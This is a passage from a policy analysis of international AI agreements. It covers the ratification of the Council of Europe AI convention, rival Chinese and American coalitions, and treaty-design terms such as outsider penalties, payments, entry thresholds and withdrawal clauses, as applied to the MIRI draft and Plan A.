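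Only the EU has ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to The European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least four more signatories must ratify, three of them member states.

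The United States may never ratify the Council of Europe treaty. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, warned before the final text was public that the Senate was unlikely to approve any major new human rights treaty. Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators loosened the treaty largely to satisfy the United States and its allies, but so far this has gained them only five signatures and no additional party.

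It is too soon to say that the bargain has failed. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention had the same ratification threshold and took 31 months to enter into force, while the AI convention had been open for signature for only 27 months by December 2026. Many states outside Europe later joined the cybercrime convention. A stricter AI convention might also have lost the five countries' signatures without gaining any ratifications elsewhere.

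In its declaration, the EU promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, which was already law, so its ratification does not prove that states will accept new burdens. Norway has also promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose to take other measures. Most signatories have yet to announce a choice and can wait until they ratify.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

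China and the United States have each gathered partners. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, and says the founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

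By November the reported number of founding members had risen to 38, probably because nine more countries signed after the ceremony. China was the first to approve the agreement, through its legislature's Standing Committee, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations to make the organisation fully operational were still under way.

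The agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). Neither these broad aims nor China's public account of its priorities includes a limit on AI development or any inspections. Members would probably have to change very little, although their contributions to the budget could become a real cost.

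Help with AI attracts many countries to these agreements. China has made it a priority to build AI capacity in the Global South (mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). Most of these countries depend on American or Chinese technology, which helps explain why, as Chatham House observes, they put access before rules. The appeal of such help fits the finding that environmental treaties with assistance for developing countries had many more members than those without it.

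Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025, aims to protect its partners' supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things that AI needs. Its members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. *U.S., nine partners sign deal to secure AI technology supply chains* (Alsaidi, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, gives the number as eight. Nine is more likely to be right because Alsaidi names every partner.

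The declaration sets up five working groups on subjects such as innovation policy and supply chain security. The wider initiative also seeks to coordinate export controls, which could change members' behaviour more than anything reported about the Shanghai organisation. A country that adopts such controls may lose sales to China. But the declaration does not require members to restrain their own AI development, and one of its aims is to help them adopt AI faster.

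Taiwan and the Netherlands, two essential chip suppliers, are not among the named signatories, though they can cooperate with the United States in other ways.

Neither group has the free-rider problem that weakens agreements on shared dangers, because a country that stays out may miss the benefits. China can direct its training and technology to members, and the United States can favour its partners in joint projects. The number of countries in these groups is therefore a poor guide to how many would join an agreement on restraint.

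Chatham House calls Pax Silica a "coalition of capabilities", based more on economic interests than on shared values. It might later become a basis for safety rules because some of its members have technology they could withhold. For now, it is largely aimed at competing with China.

### Autonomous weapons and the Manchester Compact

Rival states still negotiate at the United Nations. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

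That omission probably made the decision possible. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members normally decide by consensus, so either country could have blocked the mandate.

The Council of Europe decided early that its treaty would be binding, then loosened its contents. In Geneva, states will settle the contents first, so they can argue for precise rules without knowing whether they will have to follow them. When the two years are up, they may have to choose between a treaty that some military powers reject and a text that binds nobody. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi argued in 2024 that the convention's exemptions were a sign that UN efforts on AI might not produce a binding treaty. The Geneva decision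 does not yet show whether Javadi was right.

Britain is also starting with principles. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

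Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law. Starting with principles could help bring in governments that would refuse detailed rules at the outset. Britain would also be asking others to accept independent checks before it had passed its own law. The EU, by contrast, had nearly completed its AI Act when it entered the final Council of Europe talks.

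The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so even a modest compact would have members that most AI agreements lack. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump rejected global AI rules in November. Human control is probably the easiest part to agree on, since Trump and Xi have already accepted it for major military operations. Independent checks would require much more of governments and companies, and negotiators may have to soften or drop them to keep the United States and China in.

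### What might explain the pattern

The New Delhi Declaration, which has the most signatories, is voluntary. The Council of Europe convention, which would create legal duties to protect people from harmful uses of AI, has one party. This looks like the trade-off between strictness and membership that Barrett's theory predicts.

States also seem less willing to support military AI declarations that ask for more specific steps. About 60 countries supported the general call in The Hague in 2023, and a similar number supported the more practical text in Seoul the following year. In 2026, only 35 supported the more specific steps that the hosts proposed in A Coruña. But American policy and relations with Europe had also changed by then, so the wording may not be the main reason for the fall.

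Strictness does not explain well which states signed the summit declarations. None of the declarations required much, yet China signed at Bletchley, stayed out in Seoul, and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. The United States signed all of them except the one in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. A vague text can lose members that want something more useful. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

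Rivalry between blocs better explains the Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica. None of the seven countries named as members of the Shanghai organisation is among the ten that signed the San Francisco Declaration. Rivalry also influenced the Council of Europe talks, since the Biden administration saw the treaty partly as a tool in its contest with China. However, the United States and China both signed in New Delhi after Pax Silica had begun, so rivalry does not stop them from supporting the same text when it commits them to little.

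Signing requires little of a state, which probably explains much of the gap in membership between declarations and treaties. The Council of Europe convention is the most useful evidence, because 21 signatories accepted the same text but only one has taken the binding step of ratifying it. Some of the others may ratify later, since parliaments are often slow.

Whether a state joins an agreement can also depend on who governs it at the time. The United States took part in all six agreements dated before Trump returned to office in January 2025, but in only three of the six dated since. The texts did not become nearly strict enough to explain that drop.

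These explanations overlap so much that a dozen cases are too few to separate them. A single declaration may be voluntary, require little of its signatories and be led by a friendly government. The cases are also not independent. Four come from one series of AI summits and three from one series of military conferences, so the table describes about seven diplomatic processes.

The table contains no strict agreement on frontier AI. Governments may have dropped demanding proposals before there was an agreement to sign, as environmental negotiators sometimes do. The table shows that many states will join undemanding AI agreements, but we can't tell from it how many would join one that required them to stop a training run.

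## Terms that win members without weakening the rules

A government might reject a limit on AI training by itself but accept one in an agreement that also made joining more attractive or staying out less so. Negotiators of earlier treaties did this by penalising outsiders, paying reluctant states, delaying everyone's duties until enough states had joined, requiring less of some members, and letting members leave.

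### Penalties on outsiders

A penalty on outsiders makes free riding less attractive. In Barrett's example of 100 states, a member gains 2.5 by leaving while the others carry on. Suppose the members also restrict trade with outsiders, so that each outsider loses 0.1 for every member. With ten members, an outsider loses only 1 and still does better outside. With 30, it loses 3 and would rather join. Once membership passes 25, states do better by joining, and each new member increases the loss from staying out, until all 100 states belong.

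The Montreal Protocol used this kind of pressure. From 1990 its parties stopped importing CFCs from states outside the treaty, and later banned imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. An outsider could escape the restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported such goods, joined in 1992, the year before the product ban began. Every UN member state eventually ratified the treaty, though the penalties weren't the only reason, because the parties also offered money. The threat was easy to believe because companies that had given up CFCs at home were happy to see their governments shut out foreign competitors that had not.

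The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty for climate change in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated which of 15 countries and regions would join, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable groups hardly cut emissions. At $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, but at $100 few joined even when the tariff was 10%. A penalty can therefore let an agreement set stricter rules without losing members, but only up to a point. The simulation assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and Nordhaus would change international trade law to try to prevent this.

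*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) applies the idea to AI. An international body would certify states, rather than companies, based on whether they have adequate AI rules and enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. AI companies would then have a commercial reason to want their government to join.

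The import ban would be hard to apply because customs officers cannot tell whether a company used an uncertified AI model to design a car. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same problem when they considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics. They decided in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. A ban on AI services from uncertified states would be easier to enforce than one on everything AI helped to make.

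Trade penalties may also be too small to bring a state in. If a state's exports to members equal 10% of its national income, a 5% tariff on those exports costs it at most about 0.5% of that income. A government that expects advanced AI to transform its economy, or to give it power over its rivals, would probably accept that loss and stay out.

Denying chips to outsiders would hurt them more, because they need chips to build frontier AI. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would turn existing export controls on chips into a non-proliferation regime. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also relies on chips in its plan for a halt to superintelligence. It notes that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would lose value. However, researchers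 outside the agreement could keep improving algorithms and so do more with the chips they had.

A penalty persuades states to join an agreement only if joining ends the penalty. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions don't depend on whether China accepts a safety rule, so they slow China down without giving it a reason to join. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make a later threat to withhold chips less effective.

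### Why a leading power is hard to shut out

These penalties work best against states that need the members more than the members need them. In 2012 the European Union began charging foreign airlines for emissions from flights to and from Europe. China told its airlines not to pay, American legislators prepared a law that would let their government forbid American airlines from complying, and in November the EU suspended the charge on intercontinental flights.

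A club would find it harder to shut the United States out of frontier AI. American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands make things those companies cannot do without, but both depend on American technology and military support. China is easier to deprive of chips, but it could withhold critical minerals in return. The MIRI group accepts that the United States and China must both be members, and would use penalties only to get other countries to join.

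Penalties are more promising once the two leading powers have agreed, because most other countries with many advanced chips trade heavily with one or both of them. Today each power is gathering its own partners instead. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed an American declaration on AI opportunity in June.

### Payments and shared benefits

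Payments can persuade a state to join when it would lose by complying even if every other state complied too. In the earlier example of ten states, the one least exposed to the danger would lose 5 on balance, although its restraint would be worth 27 to the other nine. A payment of just over 5 would make joining better for it than having no agreement. But if the nine would go ahead without it, it could stay out and still gain 4.5 from their restraint, so they would have to pay it at least 9.5. That is a little over 1 each, and the total is still well below the 27 they would gain.

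The parties to the Montreal Protocol made such a bargain with developing countries. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, partly because new chemicals and equipment would be expensive. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of switching, such as refitting a refrigerator factory. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. Donors agreed to a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

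The sums were modest because the fund paid only the extra cost of complying. Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appear to have made extra refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. If people could sell unmonitored chips at a generous price under an AI agreement, they might acquire chips just to sell them.

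The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. This gave governments benefits they could point to, such as power stations and radiation treatment for cancer.

Sharing the technology also spread the ability to make weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Exporters tightened their rules after the Indian test, but in 2008 they exempted India from the main restriction, which gave a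 non-member much of what the treaty had promised to members.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and keep non-members from undercutting the rules. Under the MIRI group's proposal, members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with expertise and costs.

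AI may be easier to share safely than a nuclear reactor. A government can use a model that runs in another country's data centre without holding the model or the chips, and the host can cut off access the same day if the government breaks the rules. But the government would depend on the host's goodwill. If the host could also cut off access during a trade dispute, cautious governments would value that access less and might prefer to build their own systems.

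A state that hopes to lead in AI would have even less reason to accept, because it would give up the chance to own the technology for permission to use it.

### Entry thresholds

An entry threshold, the ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone, reassures a government that it will not be restraining itself alone. It also helps penalties work. In the trade example, an agreement that took effect with ten members would not attract other states. If it took effect only with 30, no state would be bound until the penalty was large enough to bring in the others.

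Negotiators have chosen very different thresholds.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 states with at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals | In force after 15 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 states on a list | Not in force |
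| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 states, including rich countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions | In force after seven years |

The Montreal Protocol's rule for entry into force counted ratifying countries' consumption of ozone-depleting substances as well as their number, so eleven small countries could not bring the treaty into force by themselves. No single country could easily block it either.

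The test-ban treaty cannot enter into force until it is ratified by all 44 listed states, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. India objected to being on the list and never signed, and neither did Pakistan or North Korea. The United States and China signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Most of the world has ratified the treaty, and its monitoring stations already operate, but inspectors cannot visit suspicious sites under the treaty until it is in force.

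A threshold can also give a late joiner bargaining power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty could not reach its threshold of 55% of emissions without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

The threshold for an AI agreement to take effect should probably count computing power. Suppose the United States had 65% of the world's frontier compute, China 20% and all other states 15%. With a threshold of 85%, neither leader would have to stop until both were bound, and the two could bring the agreement into effect without anyone else. A threshold of 95% would give a veto to any group of other states with more than 5%.

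*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets a much lower bar. Its draft treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Iceland and Uruguay could bring it into force, and it would then bind only them. That does no harm and might help a movement to start, but it doesn't reassure a leading state. If the United States ratified third, it would have to obey the cap while China remained free to exceed it.

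### Framework conventions and later limits

States may also hesitate because they do not yet know how large the danger is or how much a limit will cost. A framework convention lets them join first and settle the limits later in separate treaties, called protocols. The 1985 ozone convention required no cuts, but it gave governments a place to meet and a shared body of evidence. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol.

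The Montreal Protocol also included a way to make its rules stricter. If two-thirds of the parties agreed to faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covered, the change bound every party without new ratification. A state that disagreed had to comply or leave. Adding a new chemical still required ratification, so governments kept control over the larger steps.

The weakness of a framework is that states can stop at the first stage. The 1992 climate convention gained nearly universal membership, but 13 years passed before its first protocol with binding emissions cuts entered into force. Scholefield and colleagues list several proposals for AI, including a framework convention on global AI challenges proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024). Under this convention, an international laboratory would develop models above one level of risk, and states would prohibit models above a higher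 level until adequate safeguards existed.

There may not be time for years of research before the first limit on AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) therefore proposes that states accept a limit on training compute at the start and settle the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would spend the first period working out what evidence of safety would justify a higher limit. This would protect everyone while researchers study the problem, but governments would have to accept the hardest duty first, whereas the ozone convention attracted members by leaving that duty for later.

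### Asking more of some states than of others

A treaty can also set unequal duties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, and bars all other members from having any. The five promise only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, without a deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union would not have joined if the treaty had required them to disarm at once.

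The bargain has held well, and 191 states have joined. It also caused lasting resentment. India refused to join a treaty that divided states into two classes, and many members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Those members lost some leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and could no longer make renewal depend on disarmament.

An AI agreement that let today's leading states keep more capable models than anyone else would repeat this problem. It would also be less safe than it looks, because a leading state could lose control of its own AI. Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project makes this point in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), saying that advanced AI would be much more dangerous to the state that owns it than nuclear weapons are. Giving poorer states more time to set up inspections, as the Montreal Protocol gave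 them more time to cut CFCs, would do less harm than permanently allowing the leading states more capable models.

### The right to leave

A state is more willing to join if it can leave when circumstances change. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state if all goes well, but there is a 20% chance that an outsider begins to overtake the members. If the state could not leave, it would lose 60 in that case, so joining would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −4. If it could leave in time and lose only 5, joining would be worth 7.

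*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) discusses how withdrawal terms affect the decision to join. A member could use a right to leave either to escape a failing agreement or to race ahead once its position had improved, so its partners have to allow for both.

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, because it wanted to build such defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states.

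North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a notice period may achieve. North Korea gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it had to give only one more day's notice. By then it had built much of what it needed for a weapon while still a member, and it tested one in 2006. Many governments have never recognised the withdrawal as valid, but neither their refusal nor the sanctions that followed brought North Korea back into the treaty.

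Finke recommends that an AI agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension, and that a member be able to leave with four months' notice if it gives reasons. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider gets enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began could leave the agreement by the time the outsider finished. Four months is shorter than most of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau studied.

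A short notice period protects members against an outsider, but a longer one would protect them better against each other, because they would have more time to persuade a departing state to stay or to prepare for its absence. If the wait is too long, however, a state that wants to leave may prefer to advance in secret. An open departure is less dangerous because a rival can give its own notice the next day and be free of the rules almost as soon.

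Governments may accept a fixed term of five years when they would refuse an unlimited commitment, and nobody can dispute when the term ends. But Finke points out that companies that expect the limits to end can spend the last years preparing to race. The Washington naval treaty could not end before the close of 1936, and Japan gave the required two years' notice as soon as that date allowed. In Gan's worked example, cooperation lasts less than a third of five years, so a five-year term would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute.

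Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. That would make the agreement firmer, but a government's view of AI can change quickly, and a president would struggle to persuade the Senate to accept a treaty with no way to withdraw.

### How two AI proposals combine these terms

Two detailed proposals show how the terms fit together. One is the MIRI group's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The other is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends but does not predict.

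| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Get no AI chips and may face sanctions or, as a last resort, force | Cannot buy new chips without a licence |
| Benefits for other states | Use of monitored chips, help with costs | Data centres, access to AI models, a share of the wealth |
| Limit | No training above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for safe uses | A ceiling on ability that rises at the same rate for the United States and China |
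| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Mainly the United States and China |
| If a member leaves | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its large chip clusters | The two powers destroy the data centres built under the deal |
| Duration | Unlimited | Until AI is safe enough to continue, around 2040 in the scenario |

Both proposals give some states more power than others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but neither copies its permanent division between states that may have the technology and states that may not. Under the MIRI draft, other states can attend meetings and suggest changes, but the two leading powers can amend the agreement without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes other states as something like observers and says including them "isn't strictly necessary" because they can do so little with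 AI. That may be true at first, but including them would matter more as chips spread and algorithms improved. Countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea might also want a vote in return for withholding their exports.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder than other treaties do. A departing state would have 12 months to hand over or disable its large clusters of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, while inspectors watched. This would stop a member from using the agreement to prepare for a race, but it also makes joining riskier. In the earlier example, if the state's loss from leaving rose from 5 to 30, the value of membership would fall from 7 to 2. With a 30% chance of trouble, the value would be −2, and the state would stay out. The requirement might also fail when it was needed most, since a government determined to race would probably refuse to hand over its chips.

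Plan A relies instead on the threat of destroying the data centres that the two powers would build in Mongolia and Canada. The hosts would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy, according to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. A state that broke the deal would lose its new computing power whether or not it honoured an exit clause. But the arrangement depends on how certain the destruction is, because a side that saved its data centres would enter the race far ahead, with much more compute than anyone had when the deal began.

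The proposals differ on duration because they disagree about how long rivals can cooperate. The MIRI group thinks that making superintelligence safe could take decades, so it wants a halt that lasts as long as necessary, with a review every three years. Plan A expects a complete halt to collapse within a decade or so, and prefers to use the time to develop AI slowly under inspection. An unlimited term would give false comfort if Plan A is right about how long such deals last, but if the MIRI group is right about the difficulty of the research, a deal that allows progress could lead to dangerous AI before anyone knew how to manage it.

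The MIRI draft's most troubling way of dealing with outsiders is the threat of force. It would let members sabotage or bomb facilities about to produce superintelligence, after trying other measures where time allowed. The threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power such as Russia or India would be far more dangerous. The draft presents such attacks as self-defence, though many governments would dispute that a training run justifies a military strike.

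Both proposals also include smaller steps that states could take first. The path in the MIRI draft starts with a joint declaration, includes a promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and moves on to yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. The two powers would negotiate limits only after these steps. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions would fit near the beginning of that path. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would show good faith, but the United States would be the only one restrained for a time, which an entry threshold is designed to avoid.

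The terms attract China more than they attract the United States. Plan A argues that China is behind and would gain from a deal that lets it catch up, and the MIRI draft acknowledges that the halt it proposes would give up the American lead. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that China's leaders consider technological self-reliance essential to their regime's security, so they may not want to depend on shared chips or on data centres in Canada.

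Both proposals mainly offer the United States a lower risk of catastrophe, which persuades only a government that already fears one. Neither has an obvious equivalent of the substitute chemicals that turned DuPont from an opponent of the ozone treaty into a supporter. Plan A expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. The MIRI draft would let companies keep selling their existing models, but many investors have put money into the models that come next.
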